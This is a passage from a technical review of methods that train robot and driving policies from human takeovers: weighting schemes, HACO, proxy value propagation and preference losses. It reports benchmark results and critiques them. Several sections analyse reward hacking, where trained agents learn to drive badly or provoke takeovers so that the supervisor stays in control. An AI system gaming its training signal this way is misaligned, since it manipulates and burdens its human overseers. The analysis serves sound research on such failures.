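Intervention-weighted regression has an awkward feature. It clones the agent's steps just before a takeover, including the mistake that prompted it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, address this with a system called Sirius. It sorts samples into initial demonstrations, takeovers, the robot's steps shortly before a takeover, and its other steps. For a class c with actual share P(c) and target share P*(c), each sample gets the weight

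w = P*(c) / P(c)

Takeovers get a target share of one half, as before. The 15 robot actions before each takeover get zero, because the operator took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 actions. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps make up the rest. For an invented dataset of 1,000 samples, the weights work out as follows:

| Class | Samples | Weight under intervention-weighted regression | Weight under Sirius |
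|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Initial demonstration | 200 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 60 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Robot, other steps | 640 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The second column also shows that the original method favours only some of the human driving. It groups the initial demonstrations with the agent's steps and reduces the weight of both.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than earlier methods, including intervention-weighted regression. In simulation, success peaked when takeovers made up half the weighted data, and it fell when the researchers treated the steps before a takeover as ordinary robot steps. One person supervised each task, and each real-robot result comes from a single training run and 32 trials, so the 27% is a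 rough figure.

Liu and colleagues also tried an explicit penalty, training a method that learns values from recorded data with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for takeover states and −0.25 for the states just before a takeover. It did worse than Sirius on the same data. They suggest that values are hard to learn when every recorded episode ends in success, as theirs did because a person was there to rescue the agent. The result is therefore weak evidence about penalties in general.

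Giving a sample zero weight stops the policy from learning its action but doesn't push the policy away from it, as a negative label would. In the ten-state example, removing the nine "straight" samples would move the best action from 0.5 to 1, fully right. The zero weight also applies to steps that the robot carried out in front of the operator, so it is better founded than a judgement on proposals that nobody saw.

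### Weighting in 2025 and 2026

In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the one-half rule to train a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model controlled an arm with a five-fingered hand. They also discarded everything before the last takeover in each episode. After three rounds, the robot pulled a tissue from its packet in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 without the weighting scheme, and lifted a soft toy in 13 of 20, compared with 4. Training on additional ordinary demonstrations instead of takeovers gave 15 successes with the tissue and 7 with the toy, so on the toy, unweighted corrections did no better than extra demonstrations.

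One half is not always a safe choice, though. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, trained a policy on equal parts demonstrations and takeovers, without the robot's own steps. On two of three two-armed tasks, it did worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone. They attribute this to a bias towards the states where people intervene. Mandlekar and colleagues hoped to prevent this kind of failure by keeping the agent's data, but Fang, Huang and colleagues' experiment didn't test whether adding those data would have fixed it.

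Fang and colleagues' own method learns the weights instead. It estimates whether each step made success more likely or brought it closer, then uses that estimate to weight the robot's successful steps and, later in training, the human's. If an episode contains takeovers, they credit the outcome only to what the robot did after the last one. Otherwise, the success of an episode that a person rescued would count in favour of the mistake that made the rescue necessary.

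*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights actions by their progress toward success, regardless of who was in control. It links similar-looking states from different episodes into a graph, then searches backwards from success to find the fewest steps remaining from each state. A short run of actions gets more weight the more it reduces that number, and zero weight if it increases it. A clumsy human correction can therefore get zero weight, and a useful stretch of a failed attempt can still count.

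Cloning also treats the agent's unchallenged steps as correct, when the person may only have found them tolerable. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead models the decision to intervene, assuming that a person steps in when their own action seems better than what they expect from the robot by more than the effort of taking over. With only a handful of takeovers, this generally matched or beat both intervention-weighted regression and Sirius, but the comparison withheld the initial demonstrations that those methods normally use. When the researchers supplied some on one simulated task, the older methods became competitive.

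### Nothing is suppressed, and nothing is falsely condemned

Peng and colleagues object that intervention-weighted regression does not suppress the actions that lead people to intervene. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) repeat the objection in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* and also warn, in discussing expert intervention learning, that copying unreliable agent actions step by step may compound errors. The objection about suppression is fair. If a policy strongly favours going straight at 25 metres, the agent's earlier "straight" samples work against the cloned "right". Sirius removes those samples but still cannot use the fact that "straight" was the mistake.

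Because weighting doesn't penalise the agent's action, it can't create a false negative label. A ranking method would train against the safe "left" at 20 metres in the invented log. A weighting method trains towards "right", and if the agent passed safely on the left in another episode, it trains towards that action too. With the squared-error loss, the policy would average the two routes and steer into the obstacle. Sirius uses a policy that can keep both routes, because it can give separate probabilities to different actions.

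Ranking methods need extra rules to keep false labels out. Jiang and colleagues discard the prediction that was on display when the operator let go, so a short takeover can leave them with no pairs. Weighting can use every step of the takeover. Bad human actions can still harm it, because a clumsy correction becomes a target with nine times the weight of an agent step in the example above. But it requires accurate data only on what the person did and doesn't depend on assumptions about what the agent would have done.

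## Proxy value propagation: labels of plus one and minus one

Unlike weighting, Peng and colleagues' proxy value propagation (PVP) trains the policy against the agent action that the human overrode. It fits an action-value function to takeovers, labelling the human's action +1 and the agent's action −1. A second loss spreads these labels to steps where nobody took over, and the policy learns to choose the action with the highest value. The value is a proxy because it is learned only from what people did and what they overrode, without a task reward.

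### HACO, the predecessor

PVP grew out of an earlier method from the same group, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* introduced in 2022. HACO also works without a task reward. For each takeover pair, it minimises

Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)

This raises the value of the human action and lowers the value of the displaced one. The loss has no lower bound, so training can always reduce it by widening the gap between the two values. A Bradley-Terry loss also falls as the gap widens, but its slope shrinks while HACO's stays constant. HACO then uses TD learning to pass values back from each step to the one before, with a bonus for keeping the agent's choices random.

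When Li, Peng and Zhou trained an agent with only these two parts, it drove straight for the edge of the road and never reached its destination in testing. They explain that the value function describes the agent and the human supervisor together. If the supervisor always rescues the car near the edge, driving there leads to highly valued human actions, so the agent learns to provoke takeovers.

HACO therefore penalises the agent for takeovers. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two actions, treated as arrows whose coordinates are steering and acceleration. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A second value function estimates the future total of these penalties, and the policy maximises the first value minus the second. The penalty applies only at the first step of a takeover. In the invented log, that step is the proposal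 at 25 metres, although the pairwise loss still applies to all three takeover rows. When the penalty was a flat 1 instead, the agent learned to stay at its starting point. Li, Peng and Zhou attribute this to the delay in people's reactions, which can cause the penalty to fall on an action that was already correct.

HACO was tested in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and other obstacles. One person supervised each run from a steering wheel. After 30,000 steps, about 8,300 of them under human control, the agent completed 83% of drives in unfamiliar scenes, averaged over three runs. With a supervisor who took over less often but for longer, the agent succeeded only 40% of the time. That result and the two failures above come from ablations, which are tests with one component changed or removed, and some of these were run only once.

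Li, Peng and Zhou also mapped the learned values. In one scene the car could pass another vehicle on either side, but the values were much higher on the right. They interpret this as showing that the human preferred the right, though a habit without any preference would have produced the same map.

### Fixed targets for the two actions

PVP replaces HACO's open-ended gap with two fixed targets. For each takeover pair the loss is

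[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²

Multiplying out the squares gives

Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2[Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)] + 2

The third term is twice HACO's loss, and Peng and colleagues identify it with conservative Q-learning. PVP adds the two squares, which grow faster than the gap between the values, so the total is lowest when the values are exactly +1 and −1. If the values reached +10 and −10, HACO's loss would fall from −2 to −20, while PVP's would rise from 0 to 162.

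The bound matters because people sometimes give extreme commands; with a gamepad, they tend to push the stick all the way. Peng and colleagues argue that HACO keeps raising the values of these extreme actions, so the policy quickly learns them. In their tests, HACO's success rate was zero with a gamepad, 14% with a keyboard and 36% with a steering wheel. PVP's success rates were 92%, 86% and 81%, respectively.

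However, fixed targets assert more than a comparison does. Bradley-Terry constrains only the difference between the two values, whereas PVP requires the human action to be worth 1 in every takeover, whether the car is on an open road or a metre from a wall. The required gap is also always 2, however small the agent's mistake. (An action that receives both labels ends up with a value in between, which becomes important when several actions were acceptable.)

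### Spreading the labels without a reward

The labels apply only to takeovers, and a policy also has to act everywhere else. PVP covers those states with a TD loss that has no reward term:

[Q(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s', a')]², taking the maximum over actions a' in the next state

Here Q̂ is a copy of the value network that updates more slowly, which stabilizes training, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments. The loss can use both of PVP's buffers because a is the action the system executed.

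Suppose an agent-controlled stretch ends in a state where some action has the value 1. The loss then pulls the value of the agent's last action towards 0.99, the value of the one before it towards 0.98, and so on. The target is 0.90 ten steps before the labelled state and 0.37 a hundred steps before it. MetaDrive runs at ten steps a second, so a hundred steps is ten seconds of driving.

An agent's action therefore scores higher the sooner it leads to a state where a person has shown what to do. This gives the agent an incentive to steer back towards such states, which step-by-step imitation does not. The −1 labels don't spread in the same way, because taking the maximum over actions leaves out an overridden action whenever the human's action in that state scores higher.

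### Why not pay the agent +1 for each human step?

Peng and colleagues explain why a simpler design, ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for the human action and −1 for the displaced one, doesn't work. TD learning requires the state that follows each rewarded action, but the displaced action was never taken, so no state follows it. Taking it to find out could be dangerous. That leaves only the +1 reward, which the agent receives whenever a person is driving.

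The agent can then maximise its reward by behaving badly enough to keep the person in control. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that the policy learned nothing useful, however much people intervened.

Rewards add up over time, so the incentive is very strong. With a discount of 0.99, an endless takeover is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100, while driving well alone is worth 0. Under PVP, the same takeover is worth about 1, because PVP gives each human action a target value of 1 instead of adding 1 at each step. This makes the incentive about 100 times smaller, but the equations don't remove it.

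### Can a takeover still be worth provoking?

In the invented log, PVP labels steering right at 25 metres +1 and holding straight there −1. The agent reached that point by holding straight at 30 metres, so the target for that earlier action is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Holding straight at 40 metres gets a target of 0.98. These earlier actions brought the car into trouble, and Luo and colleagues would give the one at 30 metres a reward of −1.

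If swerving early, at 30 metres, leads onto an open road where the next state with a human example is 50 steps away, that action is worth about 0.61. On these numbers, the agent should hold straight and wait for the takeover. This follows from PVP's equations, but no experiment has shown PVP agents doing it, and several things probably limit the effect in practice.

One is the underlying algorithm. For tasks with continuous controls, PVP builds on TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't search for the best next action. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, TD3's target is the value of the action that a slowly updated copy of the policy would take next, with a little noise added to that action. If that copy would still hold straight at 25 metres, the target for holding straight at 30 is 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, which appropriately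 discourages it. The target turns positive only once the policy has learned to steer right at 25 metres, and by then holding straight at 30 is fairly harmless. For tasks with a short list of actions, PVP builds on DQN, which does take the true maximum, so an action can have a target of +0.99 as soon as the value network has learned the labels.

Neural networks also generalise between similar states. A network that gives holding straight a low value at 25 metres will tend to lower it at 30 metres too, against the TD target. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first episode or two themselves. This puts +1 labels on stretches of ordinary driving, so the agent can reach a state with a human example without getting into trouble.

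The danger is real for HACO, a closely related method, which failed without its takeover cost. PVP has no takeover cost but still learned to drive. It differs from HACO in its bounded values, its sampling and its underlying algorithm, and no published test isolates which of these differences prevented the failure.

Later work found related problems with high values near takeovers. *ROVE* (2026) trains humanoid robots partly on values passed back from recoveries during takeovers. At the start of a takeover, the operator needs a moment to align with the robot's posture. Counting this moment as part of the recovery lowered success at wiping a whiteboard from 65% to 50%. The researchers warn that propagation can amplify such noise into misleadingly optimistic values.

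*OHP-RL* (2026), which used PVP as a baseline for robots that also receive a task reward, lowered the target from 1 to 0.1 and applied it only to the first step of each takeover. Its stated aim was to reduce distortion of the value function. For example, with a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for finishing a task, a state 200 steps from success would have a true value of 0.13, so a label of +1 there would make a takeover look far better than it is.

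### Equal batches and a steady policy

As the agent improves, takeovers become rare and the agent's own steps fill most of the log. HACO draws its training samples from a single pool, so it may rarely sample the human steps. Peng and colleagues saw agents fail to accelerate at the start of a drive even after people had demonstrated this several times, because those demonstrations lasted only a moment. PVP takes half of each batch from the takeover buffer and half from the agent's buffer, much like intervention-weighted regression.

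The policy is also deterministic, so it always proposes the same action in the same state. HACO samples its actions from a distribution, and people found the resulting jitter exhausting to watch and correct.

### Results in driving simulators

The main test used MetaDrive with keyboard control. Real people supervised the training, and the agents then drove alone in 50 unfamiliar scenes.

| Method | Human steps | All steps | Average return | Success rate |
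|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 116 | 0.045 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 226 | 0.465 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 143 | 0.139 |
| PVP without the TD loss | 13,500 | 40,500 | 252 | 0.220 |
| PVP with the simulator's reward added | 12,800 | 40,000 | 319 | 0.755 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 354 | 0.857 |

The return is the simulator's score for progress, speed and safety. Only the version of PVP with added reward used it in training. Training takes about an hour, according to metadriverse's *pvp*, the group's public code. Human drivers succeeded in 97% of drives. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method reached 82%, but it needed a million steps and the simulator's reward.

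There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiments with people fewer times than the other experiments, and the table has no error bars for the competing methods, which suggests that each was run only once. Every result also comes from the best saved version of the policy, which favours methods whose performance swings during training, because the best version may be a lucky peak.

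The comparison with HACO is especially doubtful. HACO scored 0.83 in its original paper and 0.139 in the PVP paper, apparently on the same benchmark, since several ordinary reinforcement learning results are identical in both. The original runs used a steering wheel, but even with a wheel HACO scored only 0.355 in the PVP paper. HACO's training settings also changed between the papers, including a reduction in batch size from 1,024 to 128. Against HACO's original score, PVP's lead is less than three percentage points.

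Intervention-weighted regression also did better in the HACO paper, with a success rate of 0.64 in a single run. Li, Peng and Zhou started it and HG-DAgger from 30,000 steps of human demonstrations in that paper, because 10,000 or 20,000 weren't enough for them to learn basic driving. Peng and colleagues seem to have done the same, judging by the human-step counts in the table. If so, only about 6,000 of the human steps used to reach the 0.465 came from takeovers.

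In CARLA, a second driving simulator, the agents saw an overhead image of the road and drove in the town where they had trained. Peng and colleagues ran most of their ablations in this simulator.

| Method in CARLA | Human steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 6,800 | 0.47 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 5,700 | 0.60 |
| HACO | 4,800 | 0.40 |
| HACO with a deterministic policy | 5,100 | 0.20 |
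| PVP | 6,600 | 0.73 |
| PVP without equal batches | 2,800 | 0.33 |
| PVP without the agent's own steps | 4,200 | 0.33 |
| PVP with a random policy | 12,300 | 0.20 |
| PVP with the unbounded loss | 8,000 | 0.27 |
| PVP with the simulator's reward added | 4,400 | 0.47 |

Removing any one of the four design choices dropped PVP below HG-DAgger, which only imitates the human. Every version kept the ranking labels, so the labels alone aren't enough for a good result. Making HACO's policy deterministic didn't improve it, so a deterministic policy alone isn't enough either. The ablations again have no error bars, and the amount of human driving varied more than fourfold between them, so the order of the weaker versions means little.

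PVP also learned a driving task in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in 16 minutes, with a human in control for 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. In MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which an agent moves between rooms on a grid, it solved tasks that DQN alone did not.

MiniGrid was the only environment where people could see the agent's proposed action before deciding whether to step in. Peng and colleagues judged that people had no time to read such a display in the driving tasks. The −1 labels behind the main results therefore apply to proposals that nobody saw. The supervisor also had to be unusually consistent in MiniGrid. The advice in the public code is to demonstrate the same behaviour every time, such as always circling a room anticlockwise until reaching the door.

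Five students, all with driving licences and video game experience, rated the methods after training agents with them. A higher stress score means less stress.

| Score out of 5 | HG-DAgger | Intervention-weighted regression | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did what the person intended | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Learned the task | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Low stress | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

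PVP scored highest on all three, though with five people its lead over intervention-weighted regression on stress is negligible. The gap between PVP and HACO on stress fits the complaints about jitter.

### What a success rate of 0.220 implies

The labels alone did not produce PVP's gain. Without the TD loss, PVP still labels every human action +1 and every agent action it replaced −1, but its success rate in MetaDrive falls from 0.857 to 0.220. That is below the 0.465 reached by intervention-weighted regression, which never ranks the human's action against the agent's.

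The labels can still be useful, but without the TD loss, nothing constrains the values in states where nobody took over, and the policy still has to choose actions there. The agent's average return was 252, a little higher than the 226 of intervention-weighted regression, so it scored well on progress and safety even though it finished fewer drives.

None of Peng and colleagues' ablations keeps the TD loss and removes the −1 label. Deleting that label would be a poor test, since a network could then satisfy the rest of the loss by giving every action a high value. A fairer test would still push some action's value down, by giving −1 to a random action instead of the one the human replaced. If PVP did equally well, the −1 label would be useful only as a contrast to the human's action, and the agent's own proposal would add nothing. Without this comparison, PVP's results support the combination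 of labels, spreading and sampling, but don't show how much the agent's rejected proposal contributes.

### PVP4Real: cloning returns

In 2025, Peng, Liu and Zhou adapted PVP to physical robots under the name PVP4Real. They kept the labels and the TD loss but added behavioural cloning to the policy's training. The policy now minimises

−Q(s, π(s)) − log π(a_h | s)

where the second term applies only during takeovers. They argue that PVP had nothing to hold the policy close to human behaviour directly. Cloning helps to keep it away from untried actions that the value network overrates.

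With proxy value propagation, a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot learned each task from scratch in 2,000 steps. This took under 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervision. The baseline was plain cloning on about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations, and each test had 20 trials. In a corridor, the delivery robot succeeded in 100% of trials at driving straight (25% with cloning), 85% at avoiding fixed obstacles (50% with cloning) and 90% at avoiding a walking person (45% with cloning). The four-legged robot had to follow someone who turned sharply, which nobody had done during training. It succeeded every time, while the cloned policy always failed.

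These improvements are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the ranking. The cloned policy never acted under human supervision during training, so it had no corrections for its own mistakes. HG-DAgger would have supplied those corrections without any −1 labels. Peng, Liu and Zhou compared PVP4Real with PVP only in simulation, where they report that PVP4Real needed less intervention.

The supervisor in that simulation was a trained neural network that took over whenever its own policy gave the agent's action a probability below 0.05. It therefore evaluated each proposed action before overriding it, which people in the driving tests could not do. Part of what the pairwise reading assumes is thus true in the simulation by design.

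### AIM: the same labels, used to ask for help

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), by Cai and colleagues, instead uses the labels to let the agent decide when to ask for help, so that people don't have to watch it constantly. AIM reverses the signs, giving the human's action −1 and the agent's action +1 if it differs enough from the human's. A high value therefore means that the agent probably needs help, and the agent asks for it when the value is in roughly the top 5% of those from its earlier unassisted steps.

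AIM avoids weaknesses in PVP's labels in two ways. It gives no label to an agent action close to the human's, so the same action can't count as both good and bad in one pair. It also takes the agent's action from the current policy instead of the old log, so the warning disappears once the policy has learned the correction.

Reversing the signs also makes the inherited +0.99 useful as an early warning, because an action that leads to a state where the agent needs help then inherits a high need for help. Removing the TD loss, which spreads the labels, lowered success in MetaDrive from 0.82 to 0.57, so the spreading matters here too.

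The value function has no part in choosing how to drive, however. AIM trains its policy purely by cloning the human's actions, as HG-DAgger does. Cai and colleagues compared the methods using a neural network as the expert and a budget of 2,000 steps that required the expert's attention:

| Method | Expert actions used | MetaDrive success | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 / 200 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
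| PVP | 400 / 200 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| AIM | 1,900 / 400 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The first column gives the counts for MetaDrive and then MiniGrid. Each result averages the best saved policies from five training runs. AIM's budget counts only the steps on which the agent asked for help, whereas an expert supervising PVP or HG-DAgger must watch every step. AIM could therefore train for 7,700 steps in MetaDrive, compared with 2,000 for the other two. The comparison is fair if the expert's attention is the scarce resource, but it doesn't show that AIM learns more from each correction.

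The first two rows bear more directly on ranking. PVP matched HG-DAgger in MetaDrive with fewer than half as many expert actions, and it did better in MiniGrid. But the earlier paper's gap, 0.857 against 0.045, did not reappear. HG-DAgger did far better with 900 actions from a neural expert than with 39,000 human steps. The neural expert's consistency may explain this, since people using a keyboard act less consistently, and imitation has to fit all of that variation. The short budget may also have limited PVP's performance, and the two papers may have implemented HG-DAgger differently.

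Simulated experts can also give a misleading ranking of the methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by their success with real people and compared this with the rankings from three kinds of simulated supervisor. The ranking from the supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled matched the human ranking exactly. The ranking from the one that reacted to a poor current action, which is closer to the rule in the PVP4Real and AIM simulations, matched less closely.

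## Training the policy directly on takeover pairs

Proxy value propagation trains a value network as well as a policy, and most of its difficulties come from the values. A growing group of methods leaves the value network out. They rely on the result that the logarithm of a policy's own probability can stand in for an action's value, apart from a term that depends only on the state. A system can then train the policy on each takeover pair with a single loss:

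−log σ(β [log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_n | s)])

Here β scales the comparison. Training is ordinary supervised learning, except that each example contains an action to avoid as well as one to imitate, and this suits large pretrained models. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, argue that reinforcement learning scales poorly to such models because training is unstable and value functions that generalise are hard to learn.

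### Variants borrowed from language models

The loss comes from work on language models, where people compare two answers to the same prompt. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the policy with a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a copy of the policy from before this training. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the quantity inside the sigmoid as

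β [log (π(a_h | s) / π(a_n | s)) − log (π_ref(a_h | s) / π_ref(a_n | s))]

DPO therefore measures how far the policy has shifted towards the human action since training began. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) drops the reference, which gives the simpler loss above. Cai and colleagues add a behavioural cloning term to that loss. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference, and it divides each log-probability by the length of the output, which is 1 for a single action. It also subtracts a margin γ inside the sigmoid, so the human action has to lead by more before the loss becomes small.

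### Past the human's action

A language model chooses from a list of tokens, but a steering angle is a number. Many control policies output a mean action m and draw the actual action from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around it. With a fixed variance v,

log π(a | s) = −(a − m)² / (2v) + constant

Subtracting the two log-probabilities in a takeover pair gives

log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_n | s) = [(a_n − m)² − (a_h − m)²] / (2v) = (a_h − a_n)(m − c) / v

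where c = (a_h + a_n) / 2 is the midpoint between the actions. The m² terms cancel, so the difference is a straight line in m. If the human steered further right than the agent, moving the mean right always lowers the loss. Nothing special happens when m reaches a_h, and training keeps pushing the mean past the human's action and away from the agent's. With several controls, the same thing happens along the line that joins the two actions.

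Suppose 0 means straight ahead, 1 means full right lock, the agent proposed 0 and the person steered 0.4. The policy has a standard deviation of 0.2, so v = 0.04, and the difference in log-probability is 10(m − 0.2). With β = 0.1, the value that Cai and colleagues use, the losses are:

| Mean steering, m | Log-probability difference | Preference loss | Cloning loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the agent's action) | −2 | 0.798 | 2.000 | 2.798 |
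| 0.2 (the midpoint) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1.193 |
| 0.4 (the human's action) | 2 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.598 |
| 0.418 | 2.18 | 0.590 | 0.004 | 0.594 |
| 1 (full lock) | 8 | 0.371 | 4.500 | 4.871 |

(The cloning loss is −log π(a_h | s) without its constant.) The preference loss is lowest at full lock, where the policy's probability density at the person's steering angle is about one ninetieth of its value at m = 0.4. The loss is still lower there because the density at the agent's action has fallen even further.

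DPO's reference policy doesn't remove the problem. If the reference has the same variance and mean m₀, the difference becomes (a_h − a_n)(m − m₀) / v, which is still a straight line in m. SimPO's margin only shifts the line. In ordinary comparison data, people sometimes prefer the other option, and those reversals give the loss a finite minimum. Takeover logs contain no reversals in a given state unless the human and the agent happen to swap roles there.

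Going past the human's action could occasionally be right. Wang and Fitzgerald treat a correction as better than the action it replaced, but don't assume it was the best option. For example, someone who nudges a robot arm down a little might have wanted it lower still. But a single pair contains no evidence about actions beyond the human's, and a driver who steers 0.4 around an obstacle probably doesn't want the wheel turned all the way.

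### Cloning as an anchor

Adding a cloning term with equal weight gives the mean somewhere to stop. Write d = a_h − a_n for the gap between the actions, and take d to be positive. Setting the slope of the combined loss to zero gives

m − a_h = β d σ(−β d (m − c) / v)

The right-hand side is positive, so the best mean still lies beyond the human's action. Every point beyond a_h is also beyond the midpoint, so the sigmoid is less than one half there and the overshoot is less than βd/2, whatever the variance. In the example the limit is 0.02 and the actual overshoot is 0.018. If β were 1, the limit would be 0.2 and the overshoot about 0.035.

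This guarantee covers one pair and requires both terms to apply in the same state. Most of Cai and colleagues' pairs concern states the agent was predicted to reach, where there is no human action to clone. The cloning term was still essential in their simulated driving tests, which used a neural network as the expert. The preference loss alone produced a success rate of 4%, cloning alone 42% and the two together 81%. The agent trained only on preferences also needed the expert for 5,800 of its 10,000 steps, about three times as many as the others. These results fit the overshoot account, although Cai and colleagues didn't report how far the agent's actions moved past the expert's.

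A hinge loss is another way to stop the push. The simplest version is

max(0, log π(a_n | s) − log π(a_h | s))

It reaches zero at the midpoint and then has no further effect. In the example, the car would steer 0.2, half as much as the person did. If the agent proposed full left (−1) and the person chose full right (+1), the midpoint would take the car straight into the obstacle. Requiring a margin of δ moves the stopping point from the midpoint c to c + δv/d. This point matches the human's action only when δ = d² / (2v), so no single margin is right for pairs with different gaps d.

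### Other ways to limit the push

A policy that also learns its variance adds another difficulty. As it becomes more confident, v shrinks and the line gets steeper. If the standard deviation in the example fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the slope would rise from 10 to 160. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* warns that this makes the gradients unstable. Its method, PACT, works with the mean action directly and minimises

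‖m − a_h‖² + 1 / (‖m − a_n‖² + ε)

where ε is there only to prevent division by zero. The first term pulls the mean towards the human's action, and the second pushes it away from the agent's. This loss has a minimum, but not at the human's action. If ε is negligible and the actions differ by 0.4 in one dimension, the minimum lies about 0.7 beyond the human's action. If they differ by 1, it lies about 0.4 beyond. The push is therefore strongest when the human and the agent nearly agree, which is when there is least reason to push. PACT's limits on the size of actions, and the reinforcement learning that trains the same policy, should restrain this in practice.

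PACT stores only the first step of each takeover, which keeps out the agent's later proposals that nobody reacted to. It also uses the pair to correct a value function. If that function rates the agent's action above the human's, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets of a suspect stretch before the takeover, with the largest correction near the end of the stretch. On five real-robot tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL, an established system that combines human interventions with reinforcement learning. After 30 minutes of training on an insertion task, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% without the policy's preference loss and 60% without the value correction. Removing the preference loss removed both the pull towards the human's action and the push away from the agent's, so the loss's benefit may not come from the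 rejected action.

Diffusion policies need a different substitute. They produce an action by removing noise in stages, and they offer no simple formula for its probability. Jiang and colleagues use the policy's imitation loss, ℓ, which is low for motions that the policy reproduces well:

−log σ(β [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

A⁻ is the rejected prediction and A⁺ is the motion the arm performed, which can include some of the robot's own motion if the operator let go before the time window ended. A denoising loss can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so once the policy reproduces the correction well, training can lower the preference loss further only by making the policy worse at reproducing the rejected motion. This could also damage similar motions that the robot needs.

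Jiang and colleagues continue to clone the original demonstrations but have no separate cloning term for the corrections. That may bear on the collapse they saw when they mixed corrections made with and without the motion preview. The results for ranking were:

| Corrections used for ranking | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| With the preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
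| Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

The mixture did worse than both pure datasets on every task, whereas poor labels alone should have produced results between the two. The two groups of corrections may have pushed the policy in incompatible directions, with too little cloning to stabilize it, but no experiment has tested this. Adding a cloning term for the corrections would be an easy first test.

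Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PreferenceFlow*, leave the robot's policy unchanged and train a separate network to score actions, using the Bradley-Terry loss on takeover pairs. The policy generates an action by starting from random noise and gradually moving it towards a sensible motion, and the score's gradient shifts each step towards actions that the network rates more highly. Again, the ranking loss determines which action scores higher but not how steeply the score should change, so they penalise steep gradients around takeover pairs and any gradient near actions from expert demonstrations.

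They tested this on four tasks in which a real robot inserted connectors, with 50 trials per task. The original policy succeeded in 69% of trials, a policy fine-tuned by cloning the takeovers in 84.5%, and the guided policy in 90.5%. The guided policy had 12 more successes than cloning in 200 trials. It did better on all four tasks, so luck is a less likely explanation, but the ranking was not the only difference between the methods. Cloning changed the whole policy using only takeovers, while the guided version kept the original policy and used demonstrations to limit its corrections. Some of its advantage may come from preserving more of the original policy's abilities.

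### TakeAD: rejecting the model's current favourite

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies a preference loss to a car that drives from camera images. The policy chooses from lists of options instead of producing a Gaussian mean. One part picks a planned path from 4,096 options, and another picks among five throttle settings, two brake settings and nine steering settings. The car combines the two outputs. Because the options are discrete, training can't move the policy's output along a line past the expert's action.

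The expert is PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving program that reads the exact positions of vehicles and other objects from the simulator. It runs alongside the policy and takes over if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs greatly from the policy's. Each takeover lasts two seconds. The researchers discard cases where the expert crashes, leaves the route or gets stuck. The first round of driving produced about 8,600 samples, and the four later rounds produced about 6,000 each.

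Each round has two training stages. The policy first trains for one pass to imitate the combined set of original demonstrations and all takeovers so far. It then trains for ten passes on the latest takeovers with a version of SimPO. The expert's action is preferred over whichever action the policy being trained currently rates most likely in that state, which may no longer be the action it proposed during the takeover.

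Regenerating the rejected action stops the updates once the expert's choice becomes the policy's most likely action. The preferred and rejected actions are then the same, so their log-probabilities cancel and the gradient is zero. Liu, Gao and colleagues add a constant to make the loss zero too. Suppose a policy gives straight 60%, left 20% and right 20%, and the expert steers right. The preference loss raises the score of right and lowers the score of straight by equal amounts. If nothing else changes, right and straight become equally likely at about 39% each, left rises to 22%, and the updates stop once right is more likely than straight.

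Regenerating the action also meets the coactive learning guarantee's condition that the rejected action be the system's current top-ranked one. But no supervisor rejected the regenerated action, so the loss could penalise a good alternative or a path almost identical to the expert's.

Liu, Gao and colleagues tested the stages on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, and success means finishing on time without a violation.

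| Training after the initial imitation | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
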